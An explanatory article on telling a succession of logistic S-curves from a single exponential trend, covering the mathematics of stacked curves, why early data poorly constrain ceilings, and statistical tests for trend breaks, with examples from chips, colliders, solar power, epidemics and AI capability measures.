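# Telling a Chain of S-Curves from a Single Exponential in Technology Trends

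## How can a chain of S-curves look like one exponential?

A technology trend is a series of measurements of a quantity over the years, such as the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, the electricity that solar panels generate, or the beam energy of particle accelerators. Many of these series rise by a similar percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, such a series lies close to a straight line, and the simplest forecast extends that line.

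A trend that looks exponential can come from a single process that improves at a steady rate, or from several technologies that follow one another, each improving slowly, then fast, then hardly at all, until a newer one takes over. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of such a succession. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats Moore's law as one S-curve in a longer series of computing methods. The distinction between the two explanations matters when extrapolating a trend, in AI or elsewhere, because a succession continues only as long as someone develops the next technology.

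### The exponential and the logistic curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. The formula is y = y0 × e^(gt), where y0 is the starting value, t is the time in years, e is about 2.718, and g is the growth rate, the yearly change in the quantity's natural logarithm. With a growth rate of 0.10, the quantity gains 10.5% a year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by g, which is 6.9 years here. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential on that scale is a straight line with slope g.

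The logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve, adds a limit. The University of Maryland's *Logistic growth* (2007), a teaching page that uses fly populations as its example, gives the assumption in words: growth is proportional to the share of "slots" still free. In symbols, the growth rate is k(1 - y/L), where L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the very start, when almost all the room is free. The curve that follows from this rule is

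y = L/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

and t0 is its inflection point, the moment when the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down. A logistic curve has then reached exactly half its ceiling. Take a ceiling of 100 and k = 0.8 per year. At a level of 1 the growth rate is 0.79 and the quantity doubles in less than eleven months. At 50 the growth rate has fallen to 0.4, and at 90 to 0.08. The climb from 10 to 90 takes 5.5 years.

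The S shape is visible only on a linear scale. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, point out that on a logarithmic scale only the left tail of a logistic curve is straight, because the percentage growth rate falls from the start, at first imperceptibly. That rate has halved by the inflection point, where the curve is steepest on a linear scale. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, forecasters most often use the logistic and Gompertz curves. The Gompertz curve has a different inflection point, at 37% of the ceiling, and slows more gradually afterwards.

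### Adoption has a ceiling that one can often name

How much anyone can know about the ceiling L in advance depends on what the series measures. An adoption series measures how much people use a technology, such as the share of households with a refrigerator or the share of electricity that comes from the sun. A share cannot exceed 100%, so L is at most 100%. A performance series measures how good the technology is, such as transistors per square millimetre or calculations per dollar, and the definitions of these measures don't imply a particular limit.

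A logistic curve is much easier to recognise when its ceiling is known. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025), a paper on power generation technologies, recommends plotting the ratio of what has been reached to what is left, N/(K - N), where N is the level and K the ceiling. For logistic growth, this ratio grows exponentially, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With K = 100, the levels 10, 50 and 90 become 1/9, 1 and 9, which are equally spaced on that scale. This advantage is lost when K has to be guessed, because a wrong guess bends the line.

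Adoption of a product can also slow while its technology keeps improving. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, compared adoption and performance for 18 products in the United States, from the automobile to medical imaging equipment. Car ownership spread by 0.59 percentage points a year until 10% of households had one, then by 3.33 points a year up to 30% and by 4 points a year up to 50%. Dishwasher ownership slowed instead, from 2 points a year between 10% and 30% to 0.8 points a year between 30% and 50%. Products spread faster where the underlying technology improved faster, but improvement did not slow in the later stages, when adoption did. Woo and Magee conclude that adoption slows because the market fills up. A flattening sales curve is therefore weak evidence that the technology has reached its limit.

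Some performance measures have a ceiling, but only because of how their scale is defined. A percentage test score stops at 100 however able the test-taker becomes. The research organisation METR instead measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), METR introduced this measure because accuracy is bounded and so cannot show whether growth is exponential, whereas a task can always be longer.

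Whether a trend looks like an S-curve or an exponential also depends on what is counted as one technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a study based on patent data, models whole technological fields as exponential and uses only record-breaking products as data points. Earlier authors had described single components and product generations with S-curves. Both descriptions can be right if the components' S-curves add up to an exponential.

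### How the curves add up

Take a long series of logistic curves that share the same k. Let each ceiling be m times the one before, let each inflection point come T years after the one before, and add all the curves together:

y(t) = sum over i of L_i/(1 + e^(-k(t - t_i)))

T years later, each curve is where its predecessor was, but m times as high, so the total is m times as large. This holds at any point in the cycle, so the total's average growth rate is ln(m)/T. The steepness k, which sets how fast each technology rises, does not affect the slope of the long-run line, only how bumpy the line is.

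Suppose the ceilings rise tenfold every nine years and k is 0.8 per year, values close to those that Burg and Ausubel found when they split the density of Intel's processors into six waves. The average growth rate is ln(10)/9 = 0.256 per year, or 29% a year, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.256 = 2.71 years, or 32.5 months. The total stays within a factor of 1.245 of the best straight line with that slope, which means at most about 24% above it or 20% below it. On a chart that spans six factors of ten, these deviations are less than 2% of the chart's height. A straight line fitted to fifty years of such data would account for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm, and ordinary differences between one product and the next could easily hide the waves.

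The growth rate, however, swings between 0.11 and 0.42 per year in every cycle, so the doubling time ranges from about 20 months to about six years. Plotting yearly growth rates beside the levels is therefore a useful check for a suspected chain, because waves that are nearly invisible in the levels are almost as large as the average growth rate.

Growth rates magnify measurement errors. If each yearly figure is off by about 10%, the growth rate between neighbouring years is off by about 0.14, and the waves in the example swing only 0.15 above and below their midpoint. Taking the change over three years and dividing by three cuts the error to about 0.05 and leaves roughly four-fifths of the wave. This works well enough for a nine-year cycle but would completely erase a three-year one.

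Summing the S-curves is convenient, but it somewhat overstates how smooth the line is. It works for quantities such as solar and wind power, which do add up, but not for the performance of an old chip process and a new one, because the buyer takes the better of the two. If we follow only the best technology at each date in the example, the level still stays within a factor of about 1.6 of a straight line, but the growth rate falls to nearly zero before each handover and then jumps to 0.72. Real data should lie somewhere between these two cases, because old and new methods often share parts and each wave in a fitted sum represents what the new method adds to the level already reached.

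Other constructions give much the same picture. *Bi-logistic growth* (Meyer, 1994) describes growth in two logistic phases, which may overlap or follow one another. *Carrying capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) models a single growing quantity whose ceiling rises along its own S-curve as people invent and spread technologies that lift the limit, and applies the model to the populations of England and Japan. The effects of successive technologies can also be multiplied instead of added. For example, a new technology might arrive every nine years and raise overall performance by a factor that climbs from 1 to 10 along a logistic curve. If the chain is endless and regular, a classical series identity shows that this product is the same curve as the sum above, apart from a constant factor. Even a perfect record of past performance would therefore not show whether the technologies had replaced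 one another or built on one another.

### What bends the line

The envelope, the overall trend that successive technologies trace, has an average growth rate of ln(m)/T, so it bends when either the ratio between successive ceilings (m) or the gap between technologies (T) changes. If the gap shrinks from nine years to six while the ceilings still rise tenfold, the average growth rate rises to 0.38 per year and the doubling time drops to 22 months. Thirtyfold steps every nine years have nearly the same effect. If gaps keep shrinking or steps keep growing, the line curves upward on a logarithmic chart, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. Smaller steps or longer gaps slow growth. Threefold steps every nine years give a doubling time of 5.7 years, and tenfold steps every twelve years give a doubling time of 3.6 years.

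A shorter gap between curves also makes the combined growth steadier. Theodore Modis looked for the spacing at which the growth of successive curves forms a regular wave. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he puts the optimum where the new process is 3% complete when the old one reaches about 90%, which for k = 0.8 means a gap of 7.1 years. In the nine-year example, the new technology is only 0.7% complete when the old one reaches 90%, so it comes late by this rule. With tenfold steps every 7.1 years, the growth rate would swing between 0.22 and 0.43, and the slow phase would be much harder to notice.

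It also matters whether new curves keep arriving. Ge and colleagues multiply a fixed number of S-curves, all present from the start, with evenly spaced inflection points. They prove that before the first inflection point, every component is growing and the total grows at the sum of their rates. At each inflection point, one component stops adding to growth and the total's growth rate falls by a step. After the last, the total levels off. They describe the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a line that keeps getting flatter. To make a straight line, staggered S-curves need a continuing supply of successors that are large enough and regular enough.

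The table shows what happens in the worked example if new technologies stop arriving. It starts at one technology's inflection point and compares the case where its successors arrive on time with the case where none arrive. Values are in units of that technology's ceiling, and its predecessors add about 0.11.

| Years after the inflection point | Level, successors on time | Level, no successor | Growth rate, successors on time | Growth rate, no successor |
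|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 6.19 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

After two years, the levels differ by 4%. The growth rate has dropped by more than half in both cases, so an observer can infer from the drop that one technology is maturing, but almost nothing about whether another will follow. After four years the growth rates differ clearly, and after nine the levels differ by a factor of more than five.

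Particle accelerators show both the chain and a possible end to it. In *Big and Small*, a talk on the growth of science, the radio astronomer Ron Ekers (2009) cites them as the model case. He says that since 1930 each accelerator technology had grown exponentially up to a ceiling, and then a new one had taken over. The envelope of these curves had risen by a factor of ten billion in 60 years, doubling every 22 months. The lecture notes *Collider Experiment* list some of the new technologies: a new way of focusing the beam in the 1950s, machines that collide two beams in the 1960s, and superconducting magnets and a technique for concentrating the beam in the 1970s and 1980s.

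*High-energy Particle Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2014) reports that collision energy rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s, but that progress has slowed considerably since. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) also finds that progress in maximum energy has "drastically slowed down", and lists the cost of a new machine among the main obstacles. The slowdown was partly a choice, because physicists built some of the newer machines to study rare processes at lower energies.

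Whether colliders appear to stay on the exponential also depends on which measure of energy is used. *High Energy Colliders*, a review written while the Large Hadron Collider at the European laboratory CERN was being planned, expected that machine to continue the historical line almost exactly. The review used equivalent beam energy, the energy a beam would need to produce the same collision with a target at rest, which grows with the square of the collision energy. Its line rises by a factor of 33 per decade, but this requires collision energy to rise only about sixfold per decade, which is easier to sustain than tenfold.

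### Why many small curves leave no waves

So far the trend has depended on one technology at a time, but most technologies have many parts, each with its own limits and successors. Suppose overall performance is the geometric mean of two chains like the one in the example, with one chain's handovers offset from the other's by four and a half years. One chain then grows quickly while the other grows slowly, so their average growth rate stays between 0.245 and 0.266, whereas a single chain's ranged from 0.11 to 0.42. The remaining variation would be too small to see in any realistic data set.

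The cycles of real components are less neatly staggered. If they are independent, the typical deviation of the growth rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of chains, from 0.11 for one chain to about 0.02 for 25 chains of equal weight and 0.01 for a hundred. The same reasoning applies within a single S-curve, because Modis observes that a large S-curve can be split into a cascade of smaller ones, so a technology that appears as one curve in a chart by decades may appear as a chain in a chart by months.

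A smooth trend can therefore be robust or fragile, depending on what produces it. If it comes from a hundred independent improvements, the failure of any one lowers the growth rate by about 1%, which is too little to notice. If it comes from three or four large technologies, and noisy data hide the transitions between them, the lack of a successor to any one of them can stop the trend. Even a hundred improvements may not be independent, because a shared limit, such as money, electricity or the size of an atom, can slow them all at the same time. A long smooth record is no evidence against such a limit if the trend has never come near it.

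### Equal fits, unequal forecasts

Ge and colleagues write that, for AI, the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or an approaching plateau. They argue that further exponential progress depends on new breakthroughs, which have been common over the past decade but are not guaranteed. The exponential fitted to the same data has no parameter for breakthroughs, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen without them.

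It is just as easy to make the opposite error and build a stall into the forecast. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since the 1950s. They placed the fastest growth of the present wave around 2024 and expected it to fade by 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation appears. Their data are counts of systems and papers, which are weak evidence of what the systems can do. The more general problem is that a sum with a fixed number of logistic curves has to level off after the last one, whatever the data. The fit can help date the stall, but the stall itself is an assumption, as endless growth is for an exponential.

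The practical difference is large. In the worked example, extending the straight line gives a thousandfold rise over the next 27 years, which requires three handovers. If each handover has a 90% chance of succeeding on time, there is a 73% chance that all three do. If the first one fails, the level never doubles from where it stood at the last inflection point. Both forecasters would have drawn the same line through the past, so the 90% has to be estimated from other evidence.

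An unbroken record of handovers from one S-curve to the next can overstate how often handovers succeed, because of selection. Ekers reports that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price saw three possible outcomes for a field whose growth hits a ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a reorganisation or new technology starts another period of exponential growth. Ekers concludes that the fields still active are the ones that have kept growing exponentially, though he calls this rather simplified. To the extent that this is true, a collection of long exponential trends from technologies still active contains few of the handovers that failed, and a success rate estimated from it will be too high.

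## Can the slowdown of an S-curve be seen before it arrives?

A forecaster who can tell that one technology in a chain is about to slow down has time to check whether a successor is ready. In principle, a logistic curve gives some warning, and simple algebra gives the exact size of that warning, but it is faint until the inflection point is near.

### How large is the warning?

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve follows the exponential L × e^(k(t - t0)). Dividing the logistic formula by this exponential gives

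y/(L × e^(k(t - t0))) = 1/(1 + e^(k(t - t0))) = 1 - y/L

Let F = y/L be the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has reached. The equation then means that the curve lies below its early exponential by exactly the fraction F, and that its growth rate, k(1 - F), has fallen from k by the same fraction. At 10% of the ceiling, the curve is 10% below the exponential and its growth rate is 10% below k.

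The ratio F/(1 - F) grows exponentially at rate k and equals 1 at the inflection point, so the time left until that point is ln((1 - F)/F)/k. The table gives this time as a number of early doubling times, each ln(2)/k long.

| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Gap below the early exponential | Gap on a log10 scale | Early doubling times left to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.004 | 6.6 |
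| 5% | 5% | 0.022 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.046 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.097 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.155 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.301 | 0 |

On a chart that spans six factors of ten, a gap of 0.046 is less than 1% of the height. If the technology doubles every two years at first, the inflection point is only 6.3 years away when the gap reaches this size.

The visible signal is smaller still, because a forecaster cannot see the early exponential and must fit a straight line to data that already bend, which hides part of the bend. With evenly spaced data over the ten doubling times before the curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, the last point lies only about 5.5% below the fitted line, and the typical deviation over the whole period is 1.5%. If each measurement has an independent error of 10%, it takes about 180 measurements for the bend to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical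 significance. At 20% of the ceiling, about 40 measurements are enough, but only two doubling times remain before the curve's midpoint. Both counts assume that the forecaster already knows the curve is logistic.

In a chain, older technologies dilute the signal further. In the earlier example with tenfold steps every nine years, they still supply about half of the total when the newest technology reaches 10% of its ceiling, so the gap in the total is 5%.

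Real series are often noisier than 10%. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) fitted logistic curves to solar capacity and to electric cars. In units of ln(F/(1 - F)), the standard deviation of the points around the curves was 0.52 for solar, 0.42 for the electric share of new car sales and 0.36 for the electric share of all cars. At low levels, ln(F/(1 - F)) behaves like the natural logarithm of the quantity, so a typical early point is off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The gap at 10% of the ceiling is 0.105 in the same units, and it reaches one typical deviation only at 24% to 30% of the ceiling, when 1.2 to 1.7 doubling times remain.

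Much of this scatter probably comes from policy changes, supply problems and any difference between the true curve and a logistic one, rather than from measurement error. These effects can last for years, so measuring more often does not average them away.

### Three exact measurements and a hidden assumption

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the difficulty to one part of the growth equation. They write the speed of growth as

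y' = k × H(y) × y

where H(y) is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve, H(y) = 1 - y/L. Early data come from the region where H is still close to 1, while the ceiling depends on where H reaches 0.

A logistic curve has only three unknowns (k, L and t0), so three exact measurements determine it completely, however early they are. For equally spaced measurements y1, y2 and y3, the ceiling follows from

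1/L = (1/(y1 × y3) - 1/y2²)/(1/y1 + 1/y3 - 2/y2)

Fitting an S-curve to the values 2.500, 4.878 and 9.302 gives a ceiling of 100, although the last value is less than a tenth of that. If the third measurement is 2% too high, the calculated ceiling rises to about 720, and if it is 2% too low, the ceiling falls to 54. If it is 2.5% too high, no finite ceiling fits.

More measurements reduce this sensitivity to noise, but they do not show whether the damping follows the logistic formula. Sandberg and colleagues give a counterexample, H(y) = min(1, 2 - 2y/L), where growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling L and slows only afterwards. They plot four such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four coincide up to a level of 0.25, so even infinitely many exact measurements below that level could not distinguish them. A logistic fit would still produce a ceiling, but its value would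 come from the formula rather than the data.

This kind of late damping is quite plausible. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, the blog post the paper builds on, points out that different factors may cause the early and the late damping. For example, the first people to adopt a product may differ from the majority who determine how far it spreads. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in populations of a small group and a large one, with different immunity and incubation periods in each epidemic. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly. A physical limit that has no effect until a technology comes close to it would be just as invisible in earlier data.

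Reaching the inflection point does not show where a curve will level off either. Sandberg and colleagues also draw curves that are identical up to a level of 0.5, where they all stop accelerating. Damping then strengthens at a different speed in each, and their ceilings range from about 0.67 to 1.

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested whether data can show which S-curve formula to use. They collected 29 growth models, sorted them into three classes by how early the inflection point comes, and tested them on simulated series for which they knew the correct formula. Goodness of fit was a poor guide to that formula, and it was easier to identify a plausible class than the best model. Forecasts that combined several models tended to beat the individual ones. In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001), they concluded that no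 single model is best for all cases and that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones. Combining forecasts protects against a bad choice of formula, but it cannot add information about where the ceiling is.

### Why the fitted inflection point follows the forecast date

Fitting a logistic curve produces an estimate of the ceiling even when the data barely constrain it. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve each time more cases came in. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast and moved forward with it, until the real inflection point arrived.

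They link this to a tendency for early estimates of the ceiling to drift towards twice the current level. The current level is the only scale in the data, and twice that level is in a sense a reasonable guess if nothing else is known about the ceiling. But a logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, so this guess always places the inflection point at the present. Someone who updates the forecast annually can therefore announce every year that growth is about to slow, as many forecasters of peak oil have done.

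Marketing researchers had noticed a similar pattern in product sales. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, report that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, as if the market were nearly full. However, parameter estimates can show opposite patterns depending on the skew of the true curve, according to *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002).

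Sandberg and colleagues cite a COVID-19 paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the actual number was at least ten times as high. The forecast was too low partly because the forecasters had fitted one S-curve to the start of a chain, and new waves followed the first.

Estimates of the ceiling improve quickly once the inflection point has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS epidemic in Toronto, found that its method could detect turning points five to ten days after they occurred. For the phase with a turning point on 24 May, the estimated final number of cases was 223 with data up to 25 May, rose to 271 with four more days of data, and had settled at about 249 by early June. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis ran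 some 35,000 fits on simulated data. From these they derived a rule of thumb that requires at least half of the curve and measurements accurate to within 10%, so a reliable estimate of the ceiling becomes available at about the time the slowdown is already apparent.

### When a bend does not lead to a ceiling

Even a clear bend can lead to either decline or slower exponential growth, and it looks much the same at first in both cases. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied an epidemic model in which healthy people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. When a lockdown begins, the growth rate of infections falls gradually towards a new constant value. If this value is negative, infections peak and decline. If it is positive, they keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until few people are left to infect.

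Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data from 1 to 29 March 2020. It matched those data well, but only 26% of the parameter combinations compatible with them led to a peak under the lockdown. In the other 74%, the lockdown slowed the epidemic without stopping it. Infections did peak, around 18 April. The peak does not refute the forecast, because the Spanish government tightened the lockdown on 30 March and an outcome with a 26% probability is not rare.

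To test whether poor data caused the wide spread in trajectories, they generated an error-free series from their own model and fitted only the growing phase. The trajectories that matched this series still varied widely. With their parameters, the growth rate falls from 0.40 to about 0.02 per day and stays positive, yet the epidemic came under control in 3% of the fitted trajectories. Adding data did not always narrow the range.

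Three exact points determine a logistic curve, but this fit allowed for errors of unknown size and used a slightly simplified version of the model that had produced the data. It therefore could not rule out a range of curves that only nearly matched the series. Real forecasters must also allow for error, since they never know that their data are exact. Still, 97% of the trajectories had the right qualitative outcome, so the fit was much better at showing whether the epidemic would continue than at predicting its size.

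A technology can slow when only one of its sources of improvement runs out, and the first few years of that slowdown look like the approach to a ceiling.

### How far off are estimated ceilings?

Wagenvoort used simulations to measure the error in estimated ceilings. Each artificial series had 50 yearly observations and followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000, a growth rate k of 0.3 per year and noise of about 10%. The series ended at different points between 1% and 95% of the ceiling. For each end point, Wagenvoort generated 10,000 series and estimated the ceiling, the growth rate and the inflection point by making ln(F/(1 - F)) as close as possible to a straight line.

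When the series ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, and half of the estimates lay between 20% and 55%. The median forecast placed the inflection point seven years ahead instead of ten. This forecast followed the true curve up to about 20% of the ceiling, then fell further and further below it. The bias disappeared only when the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. The median estimate of the growth rate, however, was within 1% of the true value at every stage.

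The fitting method had a large effect on the estimated ceiling. When Wagenvoort fitted the curve to the levels instead of their logarithms, the median estimate at the same stage was 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to twenty times it.

Such differences are unsurprising because the data contain so little information. By the calculation used above for the 10% mark, 50 yearly observations that end at 5% of the ceiling show a bend of only half a standard error, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Wagenvoort found the same downward bias in the estimated ceiling with Gompertz curves and with other kinds of noise, but not in every case. With purely proportional noise, the estimates were nearly unbiased at a noise level of 0.1, clearly too low at 0.25, and too high at 0.5.

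To correct the bias, Wagenvoort used a bootstrap, which estimates a method's error by applying the method to simulated data. The procedure fits the real series, then simulates many series with the growth rate and noise estimated from that fit but with a known ceiling. It cuts these series off at different stages and records the ratio of the fitted ceiling to the true one at each stage. It then finds the stage at which the simulated fits place the inflection point as far from the last observation as the real fit does. It divides the real series' fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage and re-estimates the other parameters.

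In simulations with 10% noise, the correction raised the median estimate at the 5% stage from 40% of the true ceiling to about 100%. Half of the corrected estimates lay between 60% and 125%. With 20% noise, the correction was incomplete, and the median estimate ranged from 30% to 80% of the true ceiling between the 1% and 5% stages.

Wagenvoort then applied the correction to real data. For solar power, the corrected curve reaches 9,035 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, nearly five times the 1,852 gigawatts of 2024. Capacity would have to grow about 30% a year to reach that level, which exceeds the 6,699 gigawatts in the International Energy Agency's scenario for net-zero emissions. Electric cars would rise from about 20% of new sales in 2024 to about 70% in 2030, and from about 5% to more than 25% of all cars on the road.

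Wagenvoort presents these figures as demonstrations of the method, with good reason. The solar series has a noise level of 0.52, in the range where the bias changed direction in the simulations, and Wagenvoort says the correction is unsuited to very high noise. The car series have only 15 observations each. For car sales, a much simpler calculation also gives almost the same answer. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, an early doubling time of two years and a level of 20% in 2024 reaches 67% in 2030.

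### What early data can show

Early data show the growth rate better than any other feature of the curve, and the growth rate is enough for short-range forecasts. Suppose a logistic curve has reached a fraction F of its ceiling, and a forecaster extends it as an exponential for d doubling times, using the doubling time from the curve's early growth. The forecast is too high by a factor of 1 + F(2^d - 1). Starting from 10% of the ceiling, the error is 10% after one doubling time, 30% after two and 80% at the inflection point. After five doubling times, the forecast is about four times too high.

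A straight record can also set a lower limit on the ceiling, but only if we assume a shape for the curve. If the curve is logistic and the data are precise enough to rule out a 10% gap from the exponential, the ceiling must be more than ten times the current level, and at least 3.2 doubling times remain before the technology reaches half of it. If growth instead starts to slow only at half the ceiling, the same record shows only that the technology has not yet reached that point, and the slowdown could begin at any time.

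Knowledge about the process can help in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues tested this with five noisy points taken before the inflection point of a curve whose ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. This is weaker support than it appears, because they assumed in advance that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, the true ceiling.

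Independent evidence about the ceiling or the timing is more useful. An epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains, and in a simple model where each infected person at first infects three others, herd immunity sets in once two thirds of the population is immune. But early in an outbreak, the number of people each patient infects is uncertain. For the Zika epidemic in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* used the seasons instead. Mosquitoes become scarce there from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. When the study fixed a date for the turning point in advance, its estimates of the epidemic's final size converged as more data came in.

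A forecaster who knows the ceiling can calculate F directly from the current level, without having to detect the gap. At 10% of a known ceiling, a logistic curve is 3.2 early doubling times from its inflection point, while a curve that stays exponential up to half its ceiling is 2.3 away. The curve's shape still affects the forecast, but for a technology that doubles every two years, the two inflection dates are less than two years apart. Without a known ceiling, the same early data would be compatible with an inflection point at almost any future date.

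## Which statistical tests can separate one trend from several?

Early data give little indication of where the current S-curve will end. Statistical tests are better suited to checking whether a long record already contains several finished curves. An analyst would normally start with the simplest explanation, a single exponential, and look for signs that it fits badly.

### Residuals and growth rates

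The analyst first fits a straight line to the logarithm of the series, ln(y) = a + g × t, and examines the residuals, the gaps between the data and the line. The residuals scatter randomly if the series comes from one steady process plus independent measurement errors, but a chain of S-curves produces runs, with several years above the line followed by several below. The Durbin-Watson statistic detects such runs. It divides the sum of squared changes from one residual to the next by the sum of squared residuals, so it is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they are very similar. The earlier example, with tenfold steps every nine years, gives about 0.5 without measurement errors.

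The scatter may also grow or shrink over time, for example because the early figures are based on a few products and the later ones on hundreds. This isn't evidence of a second curve, but it can distort the results of the break tests described next.

A low Durbin-Watson value rules out independent errors, but it does not rule out a single trend, because the effects of a good or bad year may simply last. The standard model for this is the random walk with drift:

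ln(y_t) = ln(y_(t-1)) + g + u_t

Here u_t is a random shock with an average of zero. The underlying growth rate g never changes, but each shock shifts the level permanently, so the series wanders away from any straight line. The best forecast for next year is today's value plus the drift g, as *Autoregressive approaches to import-export time series I* (2015) explains, and the uncertainty grows for years further ahead. Fifty years of such data give a Durbin-Watson value of roughly 0.3, even lower than the chain's.

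Ordinary trend tests are unreliable for random walks. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang regressed random walks without drift on time. The fitted line accounted for about 44% of the variation regardless of the length of the series, and conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found that the Durbin-Watson statistic distinguishes trends from random walks better than the usual F tests.

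A plot of yearly growth rates can help separate a single trend from a chain of S-curves. In a random walk with drift, one year's growth is unrelated to the next year's. Independent measurement errors produce a correlation of -0.5 between neighbouring growth rates, because an error that raises one rate lowers the next. A chain produces a positive correlation between neighbouring years and a negative one between years half a cycle apart.

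These effects can cancel. With 10% measurement errors, the nine-year chain has a correlation of almost exactly zero between neighbouring years, so an analyst who checked only that would take it for a random walk. The correlation is about -0.35 between years four apart and almost 0.4 between years nine apart. In fifty years of data, chance correlations of up to 0.28 in either direction are common, so these values are only moderately strong evidence.

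### Testing for a break at a known date

A structural-break test asks whether the slope or level of a trend changed at some date. The simplest is the Chow test, which needs a date that the analyst fixed without looking at the data, such as the year a factory switched to a new process. The analyst fits one line to the whole series and then separate lines before and after the date. If RSS1 is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, RSS2 the sum around the two lines and n the number of observations, the test statistic is

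F = ((RSS1 - RSS2)/2)/(RSS2/(n - 4))

With 40 yearly values and no break, F exceeds 3.26 in only 5% of cases. If the second line reduces the sum of squared residuals from 1.2 to 1.0, F is 3.6, so the test indicates a break. The *estat sbknown* command in the statistics program Stata runs two closely related tests.

The 5% figure holds only if the errors are independent and equally large throughout. In a random walk with drift, the errors around a fitted line are far from independent. Splitting such a series in the middle and fitting two lines halves the sum of squared residuals on average, even though the underlying growth rate never changed. With 40 values, that reduction gives an F of about 18, far above the threshold.

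One remedy is to compare average growth rates before and after the date, instead of testing the levels. This is correct for a random walk, but it wastes information if the disturbances are measurement errors. *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a review by Casini and Perron (2018), describes tests for a change of slope that work in both cases. The test that performs best in simulations estimates from the data how long shocks last and adjusts for that. Casini and Perron also warn that break tests can give badly wrong results if the variance of the errors changes during the sample.

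### When the data suggest the date

Analysts usually notice a bend before they test for it. The ordinary p-value is then too small, because it is the probability of such a large change in trend at one date chosen in advance, whereas the analysts have in effect searched all dates for the largest change.

Searching many possible dates for a break raises the chance of finding one where none exists. In a long series of independent growth rates with no break, the averages before and after any single date have a 5% chance of differing by more than the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The chance that they do so for at least one date in the middle 70% of the series is about 40%. *Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) raised this objection to claims that the trend of American output had changed after the Second World War. Once the calculation allowed for the search, the evidence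 no longer justified rejecting an unbroken trend.

The sup-F test, short for supremum F, accounts for the search for a break date. It calculates F for every permitted date and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. In the example with growth rates, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.95 standard errors. The test gives a p-value and the most likely break date. Casini and Perron note that the theoretical thresholds can be unreliable in short or strongly autocorrelated series and suggest simulated thresholds as a possible solution.

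The test must leave out dates near the ends of the series, where one of the two averages would depend on very few observations. Analysts often exclude 15% at each end, which in a fifty-year record includes the last seven or eight years, the ones a forecaster cares about most. Tests without this exclusion exist, but according to Casini and Perron they usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size.

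Correcting for the search over break dates does not help if the model of an unbroken trend is wrong. *Is There a Trend Break in US GNP?* simulated an economy in which wars and depressions had large but temporary effects. The Zivot-Andrews test, a widely used test that searches for the break date, often misclassified these effects as a change of trend. A temporary shortage of chips or polysilicon could cause the same error in a technology series.

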